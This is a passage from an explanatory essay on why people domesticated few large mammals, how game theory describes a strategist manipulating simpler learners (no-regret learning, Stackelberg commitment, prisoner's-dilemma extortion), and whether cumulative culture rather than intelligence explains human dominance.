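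*The rise of rideable horses* (Frantz, 2025) dates horse domestication to around 4,500 years ago, more than 5,000 years after people had domesticated pigs, goats, cattle and sheep. So even experienced livestock breeders took thousands of years to domesticate one of their most useful animals.

### Why people domesticated so few large mammals

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of wild land mammals that people might have domesticated, limiting the list to plant-eaters and omnivores with an average weight of over 100 pounds (45 kg). By his count, people had domesticated only 14 of them before the twentieth century. Sheep, goats, cattle, pigs and horses became important almost everywhere. The other nine include donkeys, llamas, reindeer and yaks. People domesticated 13 of the 72 candidates in Eurasia but none of the 51 in Africa south of the Sahara.

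Diamond argued that a species must meet all six of his conditions to be domesticated. The table applies them to two animals that people have often tamed.

| Condition | Zebra | Asian elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Eats food that is cheap to supply | Yes | Yes, but needs a huge amount |
| Grows quickly | Yes | No |
| Breeds readily in captivity | Yes | Often not |
| Has a mild disposition | No | Usually, except for bulls in musth |
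| Doesn't panic in an enclosure | Doubtful | Mostly |
| Lives in groups with a ranking that people can take over | Mostly | Mostly |

Diamond rejects zebras because of their temper. They bite and don't let go, and he writes that they injure more American zookeepers each year than tigers do. But keepers take far more care to stay out of a tiger's reach, which weakens the comparison. Inside Science's *Urban Foxes Are Starting to Resemble Domesticated Animals* also says few people have ever ridden a zebra because of its disposition. But in the 1890s the zoologist Walter Rothschild drove a carriage through London with zebras in harness, so people can tame some zebras at least partly.

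Nobody seems to have spent even ten generations breeding zebras for mildness, which would take about 80 years if zebra generations are as long as horses'. European settlers in Africa had a motive to try, since a local disease killed many of their horses. But they could also buy donkeys and mules, for which other people had already done the breeding.

People domesticated cattle despite the bad temper of their wild ancestor, an ox called the aurochs. Julius Caesar wrote that aurochs attacked every person and animal they saw and couldn't be tamed even if caught very young. He was probably repeating hearsay about the forests of Germany, and the aurochs that Near Eastern farmers domesticated may have been milder. Still, if cattle didn't exist, we would probably consider the aurochs too dangerous to domesticate.

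Diamond's explanation for elephants, that they grow too slowly, works better. A cow is pregnant for nearly two years, usually has her first calf in her teens, and then has one every four or five years. Suppose a generation takes 20 years, and the breeder uses the best 10% of bulls but has to use half of the cows because they have so few calves. With the same heritability and scoring as in the fox example, he gains about 4.5 points per generation. The fox breeder would gain about 61 points in ten years if his progress never slowed. The elephant breeder would need about 270 years to gain as much. Diamond notes that catching a wild elephant and taming it is cheaper.

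Elephant owners often don't control mating either. In Myanmar, timber workers release their elephants to feed in the forest at night. Many of the cows mate with wild bulls, so their calves get half their genes from fathers that people didn't choose.

Failing Diamond's conditions seems to make an animal harder to domesticate, but not impossible. Diamond applied them to animals larger than foxes, but foxes would do badly on them, since they eat meat, don't live in herds and at first hardly bred in captivity. Canadian farmers persisted because the rewards were enormous. Lord and colleagues report that a breeding pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars by 1913. Red deer are nervous and jump well, yet New Zealanders began farming them commercially around 1970, behind high fences, and had more than a million within a few decades.

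The best evidence for Diamond's view is that people on several continents lived alongside these animals for thousands of years without domesticating them, and that modern attempts to domesticate eland, moose and zebras have had little success. Ancient farmers had no wire fences, vets or fur buyers, so domesticating most of the other 134 species probably required far more resources than they had.

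### Cats

Cats largely domesticated themselves. In the usual account, African wildcats came to early farming villages to hunt the mice that were eating the grain. Cats that tolerated people caught more mice, and people had little reason to drive them away. About 9,500 years ago, somebody on Cyprus buried a cat next to a person. The island had no native cats, so people must have brought them there by boat. The later history is less clear. De Martino and colleagues reported in 2025 that the ancestors of Europe's domestic cats arrived from North Africa only about 2,000 years ago.

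People did little to choose which cats bred, and cats have changed less than dogs. Lord and colleagues cite researchers who could not tell domestic cats' skulls from those of African wildcats. In 2014, Montague and colleagues compared cat genomes and found signs of selection near genes that affect fear and learning from reward. So cats may have become less fearful, much as the foxes did, but without a breeding programme.

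Cats also influence people. Karen McComb and colleagues reported in 2009 that some cats add a high-pitched cry to their purr when they want food. Even listeners who had never owned a cat judged these purrs more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones. There are now hundreds of millions of cats, and people feed many that never catch a mouse. People still have more control over pet cats than the cats have over them, because owners decide whether a cat goes outside, sees a vet or has kittens. Judging control only by which side changed its behaviour more would miss this difference and make it hard to say whether people had domesticated cats or the reverse.

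People don't always use their control over breeding in their own interest. In many countries vets neuter most pet cats before they breed. The biologist John Bradshaw has argued that this leaves more of the breeding to strays that are wary of people, which could make future cats less friendly.

### What breeding doesn't deliver

People have bred dogs for longer than any other animal, but dogs still bite. Surveys from 2001 to 2003 suggested that dogs bit about 4.5 million Americans a year, or roughly one person for every 15 dogs. About a fifth of the bites needed medical attention. Between 2011 and 2021, dogs killed an average of 43 people a year in the United States.

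One reason is that selection moves the average but leaves a spread around it. In the fox example, the average score rises from 50 to 74 in four generations. If the standard deviation stays at 10, about one fox in 130 will still be less tame than the average founder. Breed is also a poor guide to how a particular dog will behave. Morrill and colleagues (2022) surveyed owners of more than 18,000 dogs and found that breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between them. Guide dog schools therefore still have to test the dogs they breed, and they reject many of them.

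Farm animals still need fences because breeding has mostly made them less fearful without making them want to stay. A 2025 scientific opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, explains that domestication typically changes how easily a behaviour is triggered but not the behaviour itself. Domestic pigs are less active and less vigilant than wild ones, but sows still want to build nests. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people, the birds became calmer but still wanted to perch and bathe in dust as much as before. The goats that hunters spent more than four years removing from Santiago Island descended from domestic animals and had thrived without people.

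Breeding can also produce traits that nobody selected for. Belyaev expected this, because domestic animals of many species have white patches, floppy ears or curled tails. Lord and colleagues collected the figures for his foxes:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

In *The "domestication syndrome" in mammals* (2014), Adam Wilkins and his colleagues proposed a single cause for the syndrome: a mild shortage of neural crest cells in tame animals. These cells form early in the embryo and later give rise to pigment cells, parts of the skull and part of the adrenal glands, so a shortage could reduce both colouring and fear. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the syndrome to the way domestication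 disrupts normal reproduction.

Lord and colleagues doubt that there is a common set of traits to explain. Foxes with white patches already existed on Prince Edward Island, where some farmers bred for them, and nobody has shown that the tamest foxes in Belyaev's herd are the most likely to have them. The herd was also small enough for chance to make a trait common. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* argues that their criteria are too restrictive, and Wilkins told The New York Times that a syndrome can affect different species in different ways. In a later letter, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson accept tameness as the only trait that all domestic animals share, and point out that it is part of the definition of domestication.

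Unlike white patches, unintended changes in behaviour can harm the breeder. A breeder who keeps the hens that lay the most eggs may be keeping those that bully their cage-mates away from the food. In an experiment reported in 1996, the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole families of hens by how well they did in shared cages. Annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8% between the second generation and the fourth, and eggs per hen more than doubled.

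## What a better strategist can get from a simpler learner

A breeder decides which hens have chicks, and the hens can do nothing about it. In most other attempts at control, the outcome depends on the choices of both sides. A trapper chooses where to put a trap, a rat chooses where to walk, and each would do better by guessing the other's choice. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. It treats the two sides as players and gives each a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices. We can use it to calculate how much a player gains by being better at predicting and planning, which in some games is nothing.

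### Opponents that nobody can predict

In matching pennies, two players choose Left or Right at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. This is a constant-sum game, meaning one player's gain equals the other's loss.

If the mismatcher chooses Left 60% of the time, a matcher who notices can always choose Left and win 60% of the rounds. But if the mismatcher tosses a fair coin, the matcher wins half the rounds on average, however intelligent it is and however closely it has studied the mismatcher's past choices. When both players choose evenly at random, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in matching pennies.

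Hunts are close to constant-sum, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose a rat picks one of ten burrows at random each night, and a trapper has one trap to set at a burrow. He catches the rat one night in ten, however well he knows the rat. With five traps, he catches it one night in two. Against a rat like this, the trapper's intelligence helps only if he uses it to change the game, for example by making more traps or finding a poison that reaches every burrow. Real rats use regular paths, so trappers do gain something by studying them.

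### Chimpanzees, people and pigeons

Animals can get surprisingly close to the equilibrium. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had chimpanzees play three versions of matching pennies on touch screens. According to Caltech, six chimpanzees played in mother-child pairs, and the winner of each round got a piece of apple.

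In two of the versions, the matcher earned more for matching on one side than on the other. Suppose a match on the left earns three pieces of apple and a match on the right earns one. The matcher will prefer Left unless the mismatcher chooses Right at least three-quarters of the time, since 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. Oddly, the theory therefore predicts that the mismatcher should change its behaviour, even though its own payoffs are the same as before, while the matcher should still choose each side half the time. Across the three versions, mismatchers should have chosen Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and the chimpanzees in that role did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time.

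People played only the third version. They were 16 Japanese students and 12 men in Bossou, Guinea. The men in Bossou used bottle caps instead of a screen and played for about a day's earnings. On average, people's choices were 13 percentage points from the equilibrium, compared with two points for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had much more practice, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only the first 400 rounds.

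Caltech's claim that the chimpanzees "consistently outperform humans" is misleading because each species played only against its own kind. Playing close to the equilibrium makes a player hard to exploit, but it doesn't exploit the opponent. In ordinary matching pennies, someone who chose Right 63% of the time could lose 63% of the rounds to an opponent who noticed, but would lose only half to one who kept choosing evenly at random. So we can't tell from the experiment whether a chimpanzee would beat a person.

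Martin and colleagues suggested that chimpanzees may be specialised for competition, and that humans may have lost some of this ability as they evolved language. Results from pigeons make that explanation less convincing. Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, tested pairs of pigeons on the same games, again only against their own species, and found that the pigeons also reached the equilibrium. The pigeons' choices also followed the matching law, and a simple computer model of learning from reward produced the same result.

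In *Game theory without theory*, Keller (2022) linked pigeons with pigeons, people with people, and people with pigeons, so that each player's choices determined the other's rewards. When a game had an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, choices drifted towards it in every pairing. In rock-paper-scissors, which has no such equilibrium, players chose the three options about equally often. Keller argues that reward alone explains these results, without any reasoning about the opponent. If he is right, an animal can protect itself in a game of pure conflict without understanding that it is playing one.

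### Committing first

People usually want something from an animal other than to defeat it, so the two sides' interests partly overlap. In such a mixed-motive game, a planner can gain by acting as the leader, choosing first and letting the other side adapt. The table gives an example, with the leader's payoff first in each pair.

| | Follower chooses Left | Follower chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
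| Leader chooses Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader should choose Up, because it earns one more than Down whatever the follower does. A follower who expects Up chooses Left, and each player gets 1.

Now suppose the leader can commit to a strategy before the follower chooses. If it commits to Down, the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by choosing randomly between Up and Down. If it chooses Down with probability d, the follower expects 1 − d from Left and d from Right. The follower will go Right as long as d is at least one half, and the leader will then get 3 − d on average. The leader's best choice is an even mix of Up and Down, which gives it an average of 2.5.

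This figure is the game's Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player choose its best response. By convention, an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Without relying on this convention, the leader could get 2.49 by choosing Down 51% of the time, which gives the follower a reason to go Right. The follower gets about 0.5, half of what it got when neither player could commit.

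Hadza honey hunters, who hide wax to keep honeyguides hungry, may be in a similar position. Their best policy may be to leave wax just often enough that the birds keep guiding them, but nobody has measured the payoffs well enough to say how often that is.

### Learners without regret

A hunter can't announce his policy to a bird, but he can follow it consistently and the bird can learn from the results. Theorists have worked out how much a leader, here the hunter, can gain this way when the follower is a no-regret learner. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single action that turned out best. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the other player does. Fairly simple learning rules achieve this, and the learner doesn't need to know the leader's aims or even that there is a leader.

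Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that over T rounds against any such learner, the leader can get at least

(V − ε) × T − o(T)

V is the Stackelberg value, and ε is a positive number that the leader can make as small as it likes. The last term, o(T), is a loss that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so it hardly matters in a long game. The proof assumes that the learner has no actions it could always replace with others without doing worse.

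The leader can get this much just by playing nearly the same mix it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the learner does strictly better by choosing the action the leader wants. Each time the learner plays another action, it then adds to its regret, so a no-regret learner can't do this very often.

The right size for the adjustment depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose the learner's total regret in the example above could be as high as 100 over 10,000 rounds. The table shows the worst case for the leader.

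| Share of rounds leader chooses Down | Learner's loss each time it goes Left | Most times it could go Left | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 5,000 | 1.49 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 500 | 2.30 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 200 | 2.21 |

A leader who offers the learner almost nothing extra for going Right may spend half the game waiting for it to learn to do so. A leader who gives up a little more gets a much better result. An animal trainer who wants quick results should therefore make the desired choice clearly better for the animal, even if a smaller difference would eventually work.

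In a constant-sum game against a no-regret learner, the leader can't get more than V × T + o(T). Deng and colleagues reason that the learner earns about as much as the best fixed reply to the leader's overall mix of actions, and everything it earns comes out of the leader's share. In matching pennies, V amounts to winning half the rounds, so a mediocre learner can hold a far better strategist to about half in the long run.

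Constant-sum contests can still favor one side. If the trapper in the earlier example has nine traps for ten burrows, he should catch the rat nine nights out of ten. But that advantage comes from the number of traps, and better guesses would add little against a rat that learns well.

### Exploiting a learner's memory

In some mixed-motive games, the leader can get more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues showed this for mean-based learners, which favour whichever action has the best record over the whole game so far. Many standard learning algorithms work this way. The next table is based on their example and again lists the leader's payoff first.

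| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader chooses Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to choose Bottom while the learner chooses Right. But if the leader commits to choosing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, where the leader loses 2. The Stackelberg value of this game is zero.

Suppose instead that the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, and that the learner always takes the action with the highest running total. During the first half, Left's total rises to 50, Right's stays at zero and Middle's falls to −500. After the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within about 50 rounds, and Right then has the highest total. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes the rest of the game to climb back to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds.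 The leader earns 2 in each of them, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner ends this game with no regret, because it earned zero in total and no single action played throughout would have earned it more. It lost out because it gave old evidence the same weight as new evidence, and the leader had created the old evidence on purpose. The rescuers who left the pen door open for Valerie the dachshund did something similar.

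A learner can defend itself against this without understanding the leader's plan. For each of its actions, it needs to check whether it would have earned more by playing some other action in all the rounds where it used that one. In the example, a learner that checked its Right rounds would find that Middle would have earned 450 more. Theorists call a learner that passes this test in the long run a no-swap-regret learner, and Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can get more than V × T + o(T) from one. If the learner has only two actions, any ordinary no-regret learner passes.

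### More learners and harder planning

A leader who faces more than one learner is no longer guaranteed the Stackelberg value. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) gives an example in which two learners earn 1 each if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The leader gets 1 from the first outcome and nothing from the second, but if the learners happen to settle on the second, they have no reason to leave it.

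In another of D'Andrea's examples, the learners cycle through three outcomes, and the leader averages −1/3 although its Stackelberg value is zero even on a pessimistic definition. The leader has only one available action in both examples, so it cannot steer the learners. The examples disprove the general guarantee, but they don't show that leaders usually do badly against groups. D'Andrea also proves that a weaker guarantee holds for any number of learners, provided they meet a slightly stricter standard than ordinary no-regret.

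Even with one learner, finding the best plan can be too much work. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, considered a leader who knows all the payoffs and the learner's exact rule. They proved that for a broad class of mean-based learners, no efficient method can always get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible plan, unless P = NP. (P = NP is the conjecture, which most computer scientists think is false, that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.)

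The proof makes a game out of a known hard problem, which is to find a large set of points in a network with no links between them. In the game, the leader must spend rounds preparing the learner for each point before collecting that point's reward. If the leader prepares the learner for two linked points, the learner switches to actions that limit the reward. A leader who could always plan nearly perfectly would therefore solve the network problem.

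This result suggests that a more intelligent leader may have to accept an imperfect plan even when it understands the learner completely. But it concerns the hardest games, which have many actions, so a person may still be able to work out how to manipulate a dog with three options. The leader can also still use the simpler strategy, because a computer can find the best fixed commitment efficiently. In constant-sum games, planning is easy but gains the leader little. It can simply choose its best reply to the learner's current behaviour in every round.

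### Extortion

Researchers had studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma for decades before anyone noticed how much one player could control. In each round, each of the two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix the relationship between the two scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses this to claim a multiple of the other player's surplus, meaning its average payoff above the 1 that each would get if both always defected. If the extortion factor is 3, then

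extortioner's surplus = 3 × other player's surplus

The strategy is simple to carry out because it depends only on the previous round. If both players cooperated, the extortioner cooperates again with probability 9/13 (69%). If the extortioner defected and the other player cooperated, the extortioner cooperates with probability 7/13 (54%). If the other player defected, the extortioner always defects.

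Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give an elementary proof that such strategies work. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. From one round to the next, the extortioner's chance of cooperating differs from what it just did by

(extortioner's surplus − 3 × other player's surplus) / 13

After mutual cooperation, for example, both surpluses are 2, so the change is −4/13 and the chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 9/13. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game these changes must average zero, and so must the expression in brackets. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the other player's.

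The other player can still choose how much it cooperates, and the extortioner makes cooperation worth its while:

| Other player cooperates | Extortioner's average payoff | Other player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A player that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will end up always cooperating. It then gets 1.91, rather than the 3 it would get if both players always cooperated, and the extortioner gets 3.73.

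A greedier extortioner gets a higher payoff if the victim gives in, but the victim has less reason to do so. Adami and Hintze (2013) give the general formulas in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. With an extortion factor of 10, the extortioner gets 4.13 and the victim gets 1.31.

A longer memory doesn't help the victim. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Malik, 2020) sets out the proof that against an opponent who considers only the last round, some strategy that also considers only the last round does at least as well on average as any strategy that uses a longer history. Press and Dyson concluded that the victim can do better only if it has a theory of mind, meaning it understands that the opponent has aims and might change its strategy. Such a player can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers a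 fairer deal. Refusing lowers both players' scores, so it makes sense only if the extortioner might give way.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 German students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent it was. Half faced an extortionate program, and the other half faced a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but was not designed to score more than its opponent.

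The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicted. But people cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Against the more extortionate of the two programs, a 10-percentage-point drop in cooperation cost the person about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

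People give in to extortion more often if they know they are playing a machine and have enough time to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), 256 students in China played 60 or 500 rounds, and only half knew their opponent was a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only with the students who knew this and played 500 rounds. Against them, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it could have got from constant mutual cooperation.

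These people probably came to treat the bad deal as a fact about their surroundings rather than an insult. Animals may do this more readily than people. In 2007 Keith Jensen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees usually accepted even a very unequal split of food when refusing meant that neither animal got any. If animals generally behave like this, a person could extort more from them than from other people, provided the animals learn what they get for cooperating.

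Power can also make extortion profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have their partners replaced. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who didn't use it to extort earned 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people often try to extort others, but succeed only in games where giving in can be part of an equilibrium. In the study's other games, the attempts made cooperation collapse.

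### Extortion in a population

Extortion tends not to last in an evolving population, because successful extortioners have more offspring and so meet one another more often. Two extortioners soon both defect and never cooperate again, so each gets only 1. In a population almost entirely of extortioners with a factor of 3, a newcomer that always cooperated would get 1.91 from nearly everyone it met, and so would have more offspring than they did. Adami and Hintze also simulated populations that started with strategies from the same broader family as extortion, and more cooperative strategies evolved.

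People and animals are separate populations, though, and a person who extorts from a horse doesn't have to play against other extortioners. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the smaller organisms that live in them as two populations that evolve at different speeds. If the organisms adapted faster, the hosts evolved to extort from them and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts benefited from evolving slowly because the organisms had to adapt while the hosts kept to their strategy.

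The advantage in this model comes from commitment rather than intelligence. A farmer who feeds his cows at the same gate every evening can get them to come without being a good strategist, as long as he doesn't let them train him to bring the feed to them when they are late.

### Where real animals differ

The theorems about learners apply to long games, but many real contests are short. A rat that takes poisoned bait may die before it can learn from it. An elephant lives long enough to learn a great deal, but a farmer can't spend thousands of nights in his maize field teaching it. The steering strategies therefore suit daily events such as feeding and milking much better than rare emergencies.

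Many animals also have far more regret than the theory allows. The dogs that learned to jump away from an electrified floor stopped checking whether it was still dangerous, whereas a no-regret learner would keep testing it occasionally. Animals that stop testing can be easier to exploit, because a strategist can keep controlling them with a threat it no longer carries out. They can also be harder to steer, since a bait-shy rat may refuse a bait however good it is.

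The models also give each player a fixed list of actions and stable payoffs. Cockatoos added an action when they learned to push bricks off bins, and Fu Manchu added one when he found a wire. The Brelands' pigs kept the same actions, but the coins came to mean something different to them. After either kind of change, the best plan for the original game may fail, and the planner cannot know beforehand what the new game will be.

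The standard prisoner's dilemma doesn't let players leave, which is an especially important option. A honeyguide can leave, so a hunter has to offer it at least as much as it could get without him. The owner of a fenced cow can offer much less and still get its cooperation, even if he is no better at strategy than the honey hunter.

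## Whether intelligence is what gives humans their advantage

Much of an owner's power over a fenced cow comes from the fence, and he probably couldn't make the wire himself. Most trappers couldn't make their own poison either. If people control animals mainly with tools they inherited, the evidence from animals tells us less about what intelligence can do than it first appears to.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

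The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether humans' power over chimpanzees shows that greater intelligence brings control. People are cleverer than chimpanzees and largely decide whether chimpanzees survive, but chimpanzees don't rule the less clever animals they live among, such as leopards. The writer, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the others or is safe from them, and warns against relying on "a sample size of 1".

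Field studies mostly support the writer. In 1991 Christophe Boesch reported that leopards were the main cause of death among the chimpanzees he studied in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire. Chimpanzees do sometimes attack leopards in groups, and in Tanzania researchers saw a group drag a cub out of its den and kill it. Chimpanzees have a bigger effect on weaker animals. At Ngogo in Uganda, red colobus monkeys declined by almost 90% in about 30 years, probably mainly because chimpanzees ate them. But a chimpanzee is several times heavier than a colobus, so its advantage isn't clearly due to intelligence.

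The human case is hard to interpret even if we accept it as a single exception, because humans differ from other animals in many ways at once, including language, skilled hands and cooperation among large numbers of strangers. Commenters on the post suggest several possible turning points, such as the first weapons better than other animals' teeth and claws, or the ability to build shelters and store food. With only one species to study, we can't separate these explanations by counting cases, but we can look at what happens to people who lose one of the advantages and keep the rest.

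### Starving where others ate well

The main alternative to intelligence as an explanation for humans' advantage is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is nearly smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

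Their evidence includes explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made such cases well known. Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada, with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the crew tried to escape on foot, and every man died of starvation or scurvy. Lead from their tinned food may have made their condition worse.

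The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. They made lamps that burned seal fat, and snow houses that could be 10 to 20°C inside when it was below −25°C outside. To catch a seal, a hunter found its breathing hole under the snow, covered most of the opening and tethered a piece of down over the rest. He stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Then he struck with a harpoon whose detachable head was tied to a line. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his whole crew.

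The comparison is somewhat unfair to Franklin's men. About 105 of them left the ships, many probably already ill, while Amundsen had only six companions to feed. Even good hunters might have struggled to keep so many people alive.

Food was less scarce for Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860–61 and died on the way back. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that the Yandruwandha people gave them nardoo, a clover-like plant containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in a way that removed the enzyme, but Burke and Wills ate it raw and developed beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha, and a rescue party found him alive in September 1861.

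Boyd and his co-authors' best example is a group that struggled in its own homeland. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors, following custom, buried the dead with their belongings. For about 40 years afterwards, the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these tools and needed them, but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they took up the tools at once. Their population, which had been falling, began to rise. The Polar Inuit had grown up in the Arctic and were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents, so lost knowledge is by far the most likely reason for their difficulties.

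### How knowledge accumulates

Copying other people doesn't automatically make a population better off. Suppose the right hunting technique gives a benefit of 10, and the effort of working it out takes away 4, leaving a gain of 6. A copier avoids that effort, but gets the 10 only if the technique still suits current conditions. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who has just worked the technique out, so they do better and become more common. Then they increasingly copy one another, and their techniques go out of date. Copying stops spreading when copied techniques are right only 60% of the time. Everyone then gains 6 on average, the same as if nobody had copied.

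Boyd and colleagues describe three ways out of this trap. People can reserve copying for problems that are too hard to solve alone. They can start from the best existing design and make small improvements. They can also copy whoever is most successful without knowing the reason for the success. An Inuit hunter might copy the shape of one man's bow and the sinew lashing of another's, and end up with a better bow than either man's without anyone inventing anything.

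How much a craft improves depends heavily on how accurately people copy. Suppose each bow-maker improves the design he inherits by 2%, and his apprentice loses 1% of its quality in copying it. After 100 generations, the bows are more than two and a half times as good. If the apprentice loses 3% instead, the bows get slightly worse each generation until they are as crude as one person could invent alone. A small difference in the ability to copy can determine whether a craft improves for centuries or never develops. This would explain a sharp divide between people and apes without a huge difference in intelligence.

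It is still debatable whether any other animal has passed this threshold. In 2011, Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing case of animals gradually building up behaviour that none could learn alone. In 2024, separate teams reported that bumblebees and chimpanzees could learn from trained companions to solve a puzzle that others of their species had failed to solve. But people had trained those companions, and neither study showed a technique improving over generations.

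### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. They gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but would not start school for years. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have scored higher than the apes on both the physical and the social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

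| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Getting food with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding hidden food by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a person's cues to find food | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

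Much of the children's lead on social tasks comes from copying, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, which is still a clear lead but about half as large. Copying's large contribution to the lead also fits the theory, since copying is what cumulative culture needs most.

The equal scores on physical tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so most were much closer to adulthood than the toddlers they were compared with. The study therefore doesn't show that human adults raised without culture would reason about objects no better than chimpanzees. The children also did better on the three causal tasks that required them to make a judgment before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concede that the special human ability may be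 understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

People have also tried raising chimpanzees as humans. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their baby son, Donald, for nine months. Gua learned to respond to dozens of phrases but never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls. This is weak evidence because it involved only one chimpanzee and one boy, but later attempts failed in much the same way.

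### Hunters with stone tools

If culture matters this much, people should have been fairly weak before they accumulated much of it. The writer David Chapman claims in *Better without AI*, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He thinks technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of culture rather than any rise in innate intelligence.

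Chapman's dates are probably much too late. Archaeologists in Germany have found wooden spears at least 200,000 years old among the remains of butchered horses. About 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals in the same country were killing elephants bigger than any alive today. People had crossed open sea to reach Australia by 45,000 years ago and were living beside the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, whereas chimpanzees have never spread beyond Africa.

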